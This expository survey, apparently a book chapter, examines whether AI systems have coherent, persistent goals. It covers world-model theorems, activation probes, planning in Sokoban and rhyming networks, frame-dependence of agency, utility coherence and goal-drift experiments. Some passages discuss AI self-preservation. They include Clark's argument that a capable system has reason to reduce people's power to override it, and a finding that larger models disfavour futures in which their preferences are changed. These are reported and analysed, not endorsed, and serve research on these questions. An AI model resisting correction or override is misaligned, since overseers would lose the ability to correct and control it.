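People can also redirect some systems by giving them a different instruction, without changing their internals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that a system that can follow a wide enough range of instructions must have learned how its surroundings work.

Their agent takes a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is 0 for a perfect agent. The agent sees the whole state of its environment, which has finitely many states and fixed rules, and it can get from any state to any other. If *P* is the true chance that an action leads from one state to another, the agent's choices reveal *P* with an error of at most

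√(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a robot on an icy floor ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time. If it is perfect at goals with 151 subgoals, we can estimate that figure from its choices to within 5 percentage points. If it succeeds only half as often as a perfect robot, goals with 301 subgoals give the same accuracy.

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. For example, one could tell the robot either to press the left lever and then slip at most 50 times in 150 steps, or to press the right lever and then slip more than 50 times. A capable robot presses the lever for the more likely result. Repeating this with other numbers in place of 50 shows where it switches levers. If it switches at about 38, it slips about a quarter of the time.

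Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but they still recovered the environment's rules with a low average error. The error shrank as the agent learned to manage longer goals. They also proved that the rules can't be recovered from agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of their next action, because such an agent can choose perfectly without revealing any of the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to environments the agent can't fully see and to less general agents.

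The theorem gives less support to the internal view than the paper's title might suggest. It shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. They recover the model by giving the agent goals and observing its choices, without examining its internals. Because the experimenter supplies every goal, the theorem also doesn't show what the agent would aim for if left alone.

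### Probing for goal-directedness

Xu and Rivera trained classifiers, called probes, to recognize goal-directedness from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They reasoned that a goal-directed system does nearly as well as possible on some reward, and that earning a sparse reward, which is available in only a few situations, takes more foresight.

For language models, they used a loose analogy. They fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on maths problems, correcting some copies on every token (a word or piece of a word), which is dense training, and others on one random token per sequence, which is sparse. A probe trained to tell the two kinds apart still did so on copies fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems, with an accuracy above 70% for the dense ones. It also classed a model trained by direct preference optimization,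 which gives one training signal per text, as sparse with about 66% accuracy.

These results show that a model's activations carry traces of how it was trained, but not that those traces are signs of a goal. Both kinds of copy were learning to predict the same sort of text, and one just received fewer corrections.

Xu and Rivera's own checks also give reason to doubt that their classifiers measure goal-directedness. In a simulated taxi game, where the classifiers took policies as input instead of activations, they changed about 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the altered policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Xu and Rivera took this as strong evidence that the classifiers were measuring something else, perhaps how often the taxi stayed put. They also acknowledged that it is hard to know whether any such classifier works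 without an agreed set of goal-directed and aimless systems.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard raise the more general problem that two systems can pursue the same goal through quite different internal states. To demonstrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. Another classifier, given the networks' raw weights, did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned.

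They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, but the experiment is too weak to show that. Reordering the hidden units of a network changes its list of weights without changing what it does, so a classifier could fail on raw weights even if the activations revealed the task clearly. Xu and Rivera read activations, and their copies all started from the same model, which makes the internal states easier to compare. Sorting points into two groups is also a poor example of having a goal. Still, the experiment shows that a probe that works on one family of networks may not work on another.

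### Plans that a network stores and plans that it uses

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Ma and Rui tested this with rhyming couplets in *Where's the Plan?* (2026). They gave models a first line ending in a word such as "fright" and asked for a second line. A model might choose "night" before starting the line or find a rhyme only at the end.

They first trained probes on three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. In the largest model of each family, the probes predicted the word much better from the line break than from the first word of the new line. On this evidence alone, all three models seemed to plan ahead.

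Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the second line to the new rhyme 63% of the time at the most effective layer. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%, because it comes from only five pairs of prompts. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, the replacement had almost no effect. Those models still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, even though the activations at the line break also encoded it.

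The negative results show only that the other models don't rely on a plan stored at the line break, so those models may still be able to plan. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text.

The evidence is stronger for a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, without being given a model of the game or a planning method. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found 59 sets of activations, which they call path channels, that mark where boxes and the player will move later. Removing the longer-term information from these channels reduced the network's solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other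 channels. Removing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

They also edited the movement channels to make the network choose a different move, and succeeded 88.1% of the time. They could even see how it makes a plan:

1. It starts path segments at the boxes and at the target squares.
2. It extends the segments forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
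3. When a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another route can form.
4. When paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same kind of network as applying a learned search to an implicit model of its environment. That description is natural, but the network doesn't clearly meet the 2019 definition. It represents the target squares, and stronger paths win, but we can say it compares options against an objective only if we interpret the strength of a path as a score.

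The edits also changed the network's moves but not its aim. A test of retargeting would change its internal record of the target locations and check whether it built a sensible plan for the new squares.

### What an internal state stands for

Some of these experimental results don't depend on the observer. Replacing Gemma's activations at the line break changes the rhyme, whatever the experimenter believes about goals. Observing the models' behaviour alone wouldn't have revealed this difference between Gemma and Llama, since both write couplets.

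Other ambiguities remain even after reading all of the code. Suppose a program gives every option a number and picks the lowest. It could be described as minimizing a penalty or as maximizing a benefit as badly as possible. Both descriptions fit the same code, so reading it doesn't solve the problem of the commuter who might want to miss her train.

Another question is what a state refers to. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked what a frog is snapping at when it catches a fly, because frogs that snapped at small black dots would have caught just as many. Belrose and Pope answer that representations are always fuzzy and the frog has no exact target. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly describe a mouse that has learned to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. A complete account of the mouse's brain might mention yellow but not cheese, because the connection between them is in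 the maze.

Looking inside a system therefore narrows the need for interpretation without removing it. The observer can ask what a particular state responds to and what it changes, rather than what the whole system is after, and experiments can eliminate many of the answers. Suppose researchers find a state in Hubinger's maze network that steers the network along its route. The exit and the green arrow are always in the same place in the training mazes, so the state would be equally consistent with either. To decide what to call the state, the researchers would have to build a maze that separates the two.

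## If every test needs a chosen frame, is optimization still a fact about the system?

Researchers who build a maze to separate the exit from the green arrow have already decided that these are the candidate goals, and that the goal belongs to the network alone rather than to the network plus its trainers. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can avoid such decisions. They describe agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and claim that any measurement of it must be relative to a reference frame, meaning prior commitments about what the system is and what counts as acting, having a goal and adapting. If they are right, the same seems to hold for optimization, since every measure of it has needed somebody to supply a boundary, a list of variables or a ranking.

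### Four conditions and the choices they need

Abel and colleagues start from a definition of agency that comes largely from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. Under this definition, a system has agency if it is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Abel and colleagues' main example is a thermostat.

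The *boundary* could go around the box on the wall, or around the box and the heater. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which might count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, an engineer could count a whole neural network as the agent, or count only its last few layers and treat the earlier ones as part of the world that supplies the agent's inputs. The choice matters in practice because the best policy under one boundary may not be the best under another.

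Deciding whether a system is the *source of its action* requires a list of causal variables. A wrecking ball and its operator cause a wall to fall, whereas a bird's wingbeats start in the bird. Kenton and colleagues, who developed a method for finding agents in causal models, say that its results depend on which variables are chosen. For example, if the list leaves out a thermostat's dial and the person who turns it, the thermostat appears to be the source of its own target.

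An observer can easily attribute a goal to anything. Abel and colleagues point out that one can say a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° wants the room to be at 20°, or that a rock wants to convince everyone it is a rock. To rule out such goals as meaningless, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help with prediction.

Whether a system *adapts* depends on which changes count. A working thermostat switches the heater on below 20° and off above it. It adapts to the temperature if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts, because it always does the same thing at the same temperature. Abel and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that any policy can be classed as adaptive or not, depending on this choice.

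### Whether the choice is arbitrary

Abel and colleagues call these commitments "arbitrary". They describe their argument as "purely philosophical" and do not define a reference frame mathematically or give a formal proof.

Their supporting claims are weaker than that word suggests. They say that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries, that two plausible lists of variables sometimes give opposite verdicts, and that many systems are adaptive in one frame and not in another. So some systems could still get the same verdict in every plausible frame. A measurement can require a frame even if every frame gives the same result. For example, one train is overtaking another whether we measure their speeds from the platform or from either train.

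Having to choose a frame also doesn't make the choice arbitrary. Dennett's sailor has to choose a chart, but a road map of Kansas would be a bad choice because it doesn't help with navigating at sea.

The broken thermostat shows how much an experiment can settle. Suppose it is stuck sending the heater a constant signal, which keeps the room 10 degrees warmer than the air outside. When it is 10° outside, the room is at 20°, and "it wants 20°" fits. If the outside temperature falls to 0°, the room falls to 10° and the device doesn't correct for the change, so the prediction based on that goal is false. Now suppose instead that only the dial is broken, and the room returns to 20° in any weather. Then "it aims for 20°" predicts very well, and the device is broken only in the sense that it doesn't do what its owner wants.

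No experiment can exclude a goal built to fit whatever happens. But such a goal yields no informative predictions, as Jørgensen and colleagues note about utility functions that never vary.

### How finely to describe a goal

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* reaches a similar conclusion from the problem of granularity. Rajcic and Søgaard treat a goal as a list of conditions that the world has to meet, and ask how to distinguish a goal with *n* conditions from one with *n* + 1. Their examples are a mouse that might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and a tennis player who might want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win in under an hour. It can also be unclear what a condition means, such as whether legally owning some cheese would count as obtaining it.

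They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system, and several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

Granularity is a smaller obstacle than it looks when the conditions are known. Ten optional conditions make 1,024 possible goals, but ten experiments might be enough to choose between them. Each experiment would break one condition and keep the others, to see whether the mouse still comes. The list of conditions is never complete, but that is a limit on what anyone can know about a goal. In some cases there may be nothing more to know, because the goal itself is imprecise. A mouse has no attitude to legal ownership, so its goal neither includes nor excludes ownership.

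A score isn't subjective just because it measures fit. Whether a shoe fits, for example, depends on the shoe and the foot, not on anyone's opinion.

### Taste, ignorance and velocity

Something can depend on the observer in at least three ways. Whether a thermostat is ugly depends on taste. Whether its next click is a surprise depends on what a person knows, since an engineer might expect it when a guest doesn't. Velocity depends on a frame of reference. A passenger walking forward along a train travelling at 100 km/h might be moving at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and anyone who knows the train's speed can work out one from the other.

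*On the Relative Nature of Quantum Individuals* (2024) makes the general point that such conversions keep all the frames consistent as descriptions of one state of affairs. *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (2025) turns this into a test by which a statement can vary between observers and still be objective, provided we know exactly how to translate it from one observer to another.

In *The Construction of Social Reality*, the philosopher John Searle (1995) made a different distinction, between intrinsic features, such as an object's mass, and observer-relative ones, such as being a screwdriver. His rough test is whether the feature could exist if there had never been any sentient beings. The object would still have the same mass, but it wouldn't be a screwdriver, because that depends on people using it or regarding it as one. Observer-relative facts needn't be matters of opinion.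 Anyone can check that the object is a screwdriver, whereas "the moon is beautiful tonight" expresses a judgement that others may not share.

Velocity needs a frame but still passes Searle's test, because two asteroids would approach each other at a certain speed even in a universe without observers. Abel and colleagues show that agency needs a frame too, but it doesn't follow that agency needs an observer unless the frame has to include somebody's purposes or values.

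Searle thinks that talk of functions always assumes certain values. The heart pumps blood whatever anyone thinks, but calling pumping its *function* assumes that survival is valuable. If people valued glorifying God with thumping noises above all else, he says, the heart's function would be to thump, and a noisier heart would be better. Some philosophers reply that pumping is the heart's function because hearts exist as a result of having pumped blood. Searle answers that colds would then have the function of spreading germs, since they wouldn't exist if they didn't spread them.

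This explains why people call the thermostat with the dead dial broken. Nothing in its physics is a fault, but they wanted the dial to work.

Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* makes the more radical claim that nothing is a computer except relative to someone who treats its physical states as symbols. He claimed that the molecules in the wall behind him probably matched the structure of WordStar, a word-processing program. He accepted that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but thought that symbols would still need an interpreter. If he is right, requiring a stored representation of a goal makes goal-directedness more dependent on observers, because someone has to read the stored state as standing for something. He said that thermostats are different, because people define them by the physical effects they produce. Keeping a room near 20° is one such effect.

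On Searle's account, a room's return to 20° is an intrinsic fact, but the thermostat's *success* is observer-relative. He treats people differently from devices because he holds that mental states are intrinsic. A commuter can want to catch her train whether or not an observer attributes that desire to her.

The verdict therefore depends on the four choices in different ways. Choosing a boundary or a standard of adaptation is like choosing a frame for velocity, because anyone can check the answer once the choice is stated. The same is true of a list of variables, but the list can also be wrong if someone omits a cause out of ignorance. When choosing a goal, the verdict depends on people's interests if a "meaningful" goal is one they find interesting, but if it is one that predicts behaviour, they can test whether a goal qualifies.

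Optimization power, like velocity, is relative to a chosen frame. The radio tuner's high score for clear reception and its tiny score for static are both correct, and anyone who knows the channel and the two rankings can calculate both.

### One thermostat in four frames

In the earlier example, an electrician wires a thermostat's heater backwards, so that it cools the room. An observer could draw the system's boundary around the thermostat alone or around the thermostat and the householder. The observer could also include only two variables, the room's temperature and the position of the switch, or add a third for whether the heater warms or cools the room.

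| Boundary | Variables | Description before the rewiring | Prediction after the rewiring | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Temperature, switch | Brings the room back to 20° | The room returns to 20° | No |
| Box | Temperature, switch, heater's effect | Follows a fixed rule | The room gets colder while the box is in control | Yes |
| Box and householder | Temperature, switch | Keep the room at 20° | The room returns to 20° | No |
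| Box and householder | Temperature, switch, heater's effect | Stop using the heater if it cools the room | The room gets colder until the householder turns the heater off | Yes |

With only two variables, the observer can't even describe what the electrician changed. Those frames worked well on ordinary days but fail in the new situation, so they are worse, not just different.

With the third variable, the observer can apply the adjustment sense of "goal-directed". The box wouldn't change its behaviour after the rewiring, but the box and householder together would. These verdicts don't conflict, because they concern different systems, and one can get from the first to the second by adding what the householder does. People may still disagree about whether to call the box an optimizer, since it brings the room back to 20° when the wiring is normal. But they would be disagreeing about how to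 use the word, while expecting the same things to happen in the room.

Moving the boundary doesn't always change the verdict. Including the heater along with the box makes no difference, because neither changes its rule. Jørgensen and colleagues proved more generally that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if every part that contributes to its decision follows a rule that stays the same in all circumstances. The result applies to simplified models that faithfully represent the detailed one and keep all the information the decision can respond to.

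### Frames that predict badly

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested a choice of boundary in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country's citizens voted on how much to pollute. The experimenters changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new level of pollution by treating each country as a single agent with its own utility function. They compared this with predicting that pollution would stay the same.

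Treating countries as agents reduced the error by 88.6% when the median vote decided the level, and by 95.0% under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves system, which charges voters for the cost their votes impose on others. But when one randomly chosen citizen decided, the error was 9.3% larger than if the experimenters had predicted no change. Whether it helped to treat a country as an agent therefore depended on its voting system. The test favoured the idea, since the countries' utility functions had the same form as the citizens'. The failure in the random-citizen case may partly reflect how hard it was to train the network that linked the two.

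Their method also provides a way to translate between some frames, which Abel and colleagues leave for future work. It maps each state of the detailed model, and each intervention on it, to one in the simpler model. The simpler model is faithful if both models then give the same results.

A frame can also be wrong about what a system controls. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, measured how much difference a system's available actions could make to its surroundings. A system that followed a fixed external schedule, much as a heating timer does, scored 1 bit in a model that counted the schedule as the system's choice, but 0 bits in one that correctly counted it as part of the circumstances. Tsiokos accepts that such measures depend on the outcomes and time span someone chooses, but denies that this is "an arbitrary observer effect".

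Frames for agency are less arbitrary in this respect than frames in physics. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) explains that physicists regard absolute velocity as unreal because no mechanical experiment can detect it. Frames moving at constant velocity relative to one another work equally well, whereas some frames for the thermostat work better than others.

The comparison with physics is closer when two descriptions agree in every possible situation. This is true of the program that can be described as minimizing a penalty or as maximizing a benefit as badly as possible. Following the physicists, we might conclude that there is no fact about which it is really doing. That is easy to accept for a short program, but harder for the commuter who might want to catch her train or to miss it, because it matters to her which is true.

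### Attempts to do without a chosen frame

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) disagree with Abel and colleagues. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, they object that if agency depends on a frame, it is a property of a perspective instead of the system, and so can't be objective. Velocity is a counterexample to that inference, because it depends on a frame but is still objective. The paper also offers an alternative based on how a system processes information. Class I systems respond to their current input without any memory. Class II systems have a memory but follow fixed rules. In Class III systems, the rules change as a result of what the system has done. Kagan, Earp and colleagues argue that being in Class III is necessary but not sufficient for agency.

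Kagan and colleagues put classic on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. The difference could be real, because a thermostat that switches on at 19° and off at 21° has a small memory, in that what it does at 20° depends on which of those temperatures it reached last. Neither kind reaches Class III, so the verdict is the same for both. But a householder who learns to turn the heating down before bed does change the rule, and the thermostat and householder together would be in Class III. So the criterion still needs a boundary, and they acknowledge that boundaries are fuzzy, especially when one system operates inside another.

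*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) tries to derive the boundary from the system's dynamics instead of assuming it. Its method selects the boundary and the description of the internal states together, using criteria that ultimately serve the system's operational goals. The boundary therefore seems to depend on a goal, which according to Abel and colleagues requires a separate choice.

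*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises the objection that if an outside agent has to define where a system ends, something else has to define where that agent ends, and so on forever. This would be a serious problem if the boundary existed only because somebody drew it, but it isn't one if the observer is choosing which of many existing relationships to describe, as someone does when stating a passenger's speed relative to the track.

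### Conclusions that hold in many frames

Even if every test needs a frame, one can check how much the result depends on it. In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) treat the boundary, scale and time span as part of an experiment's specification, and they say that future work should check whether results hold across plausible boundaries. They also show that a boundary is not enough by itself. They constructed controllers with identical information profiles but opposite results, so telling them apart also requires a criterion of success.

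With two reasonable options for each of the four choices, there would be 16 frames to check. A person walking home with a stick would probably count as goal-directed whether or not we treated the stick as part of the person, because they would take another road if the usual one were closed. If adaptation meant responding to the effects of one's actions, a rock would fail under any boundary that contained only the rock. The thermostat would pass in some frames and fail in others, which tells us more than a single yes or no. Someone still has to decide which frames are reasonable, but they can discard the ones that predict badly.

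Clark responds to the worry that attributing a goal is only an interpretation by pointing to measures like maximum entropy goal-directedness, which make the interpretation explicit by naming the candidate goals. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using such measures as practical tools, as long as people state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. So they disagree with Clark mostly about whether to call the result a measurement of the system.

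Clark also argues that some conclusions don't require identifying the system's goal. He says a capable system has a reason to reduce people's power to override it, whatever its goal is, as long as it treats that goal as settled, needs to keep running to achieve it, and doesn't see being overridden as a useful correction. He makes an exception for goals that depend on the welfare of the people who hold that power. An observer who couldn't tell whether a machine's goal was to fill a warehouse or empty it could still use this argument, but would need evidence that the machine had a settled goal. Choosing a frame can't provide that evidence, because a description that gives the machine a lasting goal will predict its behavior badly if the machine drops the goal as soon as its instructions change.

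## Do current AI systems have coherent and persistent targets?

Researchers can test whether a language model has a settled goal by offering it the same choice many times, changing its instructions halfway through a job, or giving it another model's unfinished work. They have found that models pursue assigned goals increasingly well, but the evidence that models have lasting goals of their own is much weaker.

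### The network, the character and the agent

A claim about what "the model" is aiming for needs a boundary, just as a claim about a thermostat does. It could be about any of these:

- The *network* is the large set of numbers that training produces. Given some text, it calculates a probability for each possible next token.
- The *character* is the speaker whose words the network is producing, such as a polite assistant or the villain of a story.
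- The *agent* is the network together with its instructions, its tools, the record of what it has done so far, and the software that keeps running it until the job ends.

One network can play characters with very different targets. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had a Llama model choose between outcomes while playing various American politicians. The preferences it gave Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. For Sanders and Donald Trump, the correlation was 0.13. The network was the same throughout, so if these preferences are targets, they belong to the characters.

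Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that a trained network may not share the objective it was trained on, so predicting text needn't be the network's own target either.

An agent can get its target from one sentence in its instructions. The same network can run one agent that tries to cut an investment fund's carbon emissions and another that tries to raise the fund's profits.

### Using ability towards an assigned goal

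A model that does badly at a task may simply be unable to do it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measured how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of several blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the readings had a typical error of about 10%. Everitt and colleagues also tested how accurately the model estimated a block's height when that was its only task. From those errors, they simulated how tall its towers would be if it took as much care in the full task. For example, if towers of two random blocks average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 16.8 cm, and the model's actual towers average 16.2 cm, then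 its score is its actual gain over random choice (1.2 cm) divided by the simulated gain (1.8 cm), or about 0.67.

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" reports tests from spring 2025 of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but went ahead after measuring each block once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

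The score mainly measures goal-directedness in the end-state sense, corrected for ability. In an extra test of adjustment, a tower fell partway through the task, and the model could rebuild it or give up. The models ranked in roughly the same order on most tests, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. But all the tasks involved blocks, and all the goals came from the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing its assigned goal weakly, or it may be pursuing something else, such as the short answers that developers often train models to give. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test for such targets.

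*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* accepts that correcting for ability could in theory deal with awkward cases like the stone that might want cheese. But the formula gives zero divided by zero for a stone that can only stay still.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested adjustment more directly by altering the grid in which an agent had to reach a goal. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant objects that resembled goals affected its behaviour. An observer who saw only grids without such objects would have overestimated how reliably it aimed for the real goal.

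### Whether a model's choices fit one ranking

Mazeika and colleagues studied coherence. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options. They then fitted a utility function in which each outcome has an average utility and a variance, so that

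probability of choosing X over Y = Φ((average of X − average of Y) ÷ √(variance of X + variance of Y))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose X about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this pattern better. If a model chose by tossing coins, its preferences would form a cycle, like the tenant's preferences among flats, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models' preferences formed cycles in less than 1% of sets. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

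This is evidence of goal-directedness in the prediction sense, because a ranking inferred from some choices predicted others. Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes that could predict the utilities from the networks' activations, which is relevant to the representation sense. But a probe can find information that a network never uses, as the rhyming experiments showed.

The choices were also almost all hypothetical, so a model could say it would save a particular painting without having to do anything to save it. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work that found substantial differences between models' stated preferences and the preferences their choices revealed.

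A more worrying result is that larger models gave lower utilities to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. That resembles the maximizer that won't let anyone tamper with its utility function, but Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes.

### When the question changes

Some choices depended on how the question was laid out. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option was labeled "A". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, and average the two orders to get a 50% preference for each. Their interpretation is plausible, because GPT-4o consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. But averaging also removes this effect of layout before anyone measures coherence.

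GPT-4o's ranking of 500 outcomes stayed much the same when researchers translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors or inserted long passages about software. Other researchers have found less stability. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that, in a survey about cultural values, changing the direction of the answer scale or the form of the reply often moved models' answers by more than the differences between human cultures. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) lists similar effects from the language of the prompt and the order of the questions. These findings can both be true, since an overall ranking can be stable while answers to particular questions are not.

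Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, devised a harder test. If a model would rather cure a child of a serious illness than receive a car, it shouldn't switch to the car when the illness is fatal. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose each version at least as often as the less desirable versions of the same outcome.

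On average, the 16 model configurations Ajayi and colleagues tested managed this without any reversal in 59.5% of cases. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.1%, GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 74.3%, so larger models were not consistently more coherent. When asked directly which of two versions was better, the models answered correctly about 97% of the time, so the reversals didn't come from an inability to identify the better version.

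In this test, one changed answer out of 20 can create a reversal and fail the whole sequence, even if the general trend is upward. Curves that never fall did fit the models' choices closely. However, a model that ignores every improvement also passes, because its rate of choosing the outcome never falls, and Opus 4.6's average curve was notably flat. The results therefore support an approximate ranking with many local contradictions, which is enough to predict most choices but not to support an argument that needs a strictly consistent maximizer.

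The raw GLM-4.5 network, trained only to predict text, had the lowest score, 10.1%. The version trained as an assistant scored 79.5% with reasoning switched off. This might mean that a network's choices become coherent when developers train it to play one character. However, the comparison is uneven because Ajayi and colleagues scored the raw network from its exact probabilities, where even a tiny dip counts as a reversal.

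### Keeping an assigned goal

A coherent ranking can still change from one hour to the next. To study persistence, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave each agent a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news and emails favouring the opposite goal, maximizing profit, but no order to switch. If an agent put 80% of its budget into low-emission companies without this pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was the difference, 0.2.

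In a test of four models from 2024, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the instructions simply stated the goal of maximizing profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when they stated the goal of minimizing emissions. Adding that the stated goal was the agent's only goal greatly reduced the drift.

In a harder version, the agent was told to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions, which tests whether it notices the change and adjusts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, although under the most difficult conditions it kept a few shares it should have sold.

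To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token. This produced little drift, so the length of the text wasn't the main cause. When they instead replaced the agents' earlier replies with nonsense, the agents drifted more, and those that had drifted most before tended to do so again. They concluded that agents were probably copying patterns in their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this weren't statistically significant. If they are right, an agent that keeps buying oil shares may just be continuing the pattern in its transcript, without having adopted profit as a new target.

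Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 consistently kept to the assigned goal across versions of the test. The original instructions were still there, and the same networks had followed them in their own runs, so the inherited transcript made the difference. The target an agent pursues can therefore depend on its transcript as well as its network.

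In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the instructions from profit to emissions after 15 steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal. Qwen3 and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, but Sonnet 4.5 switched when it was allowed to reason first. Menon and colleagues count continuing with profit as drift, since the agent no longer follows its instructions. Someone looking for lasting targets could call it persistence. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that no standard criterion yet separates goal drift from acceptable adaptation.

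### Finishing long tasks

Models can now also work towards an assigned goal for longer. One measure is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes with 50% reliability. Menon and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kwa and colleagues, which found that this time had doubled about every seven months on average since 2019.

To finish a long task, an agent has to keep track of the task's purpose while it chooses intermediate steps, recovers from errors and returns to the main task. Success on longer tasks is therefore strong evidence of goal-directedness in the end-state sense, and some evidence of adjustment. But somebody else supplies the target, and the agent needs to keep it only until the task ends.

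The measure allows a model to fail half the time, so it does not establish that the model is reliable. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, describes results from Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of useless behaviour, from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly connected to filling up the model's context, the text it can take into account at once. *Push Your Agent* (2026) tested whether agents continue until they have completed a specified number of items, and found that even strong agents still struggled to reach high counts.

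### Systematic and random errors

Failures can also provide evidence about targets. If a system has the wrong target, it should tend to fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to divide models' errors into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose someone repeatedly asks each of three assistants to book a table for 8 pm. An assistant's bias is how far its average booking is from 8 pm, and its variance is the average squared distance of its bookings from that average.

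| Bookings | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 9 pm | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 7 pm or 9 pm, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 8 pm or 10 pm, equally often | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The first assistant behaves as if it were aiming for 9 pm. No single wrong target would predict the second assistant's mistakes. Hägele and colleagues call the last column "error-incoherence", which is relevant to the prediction sense of goal-directedness.

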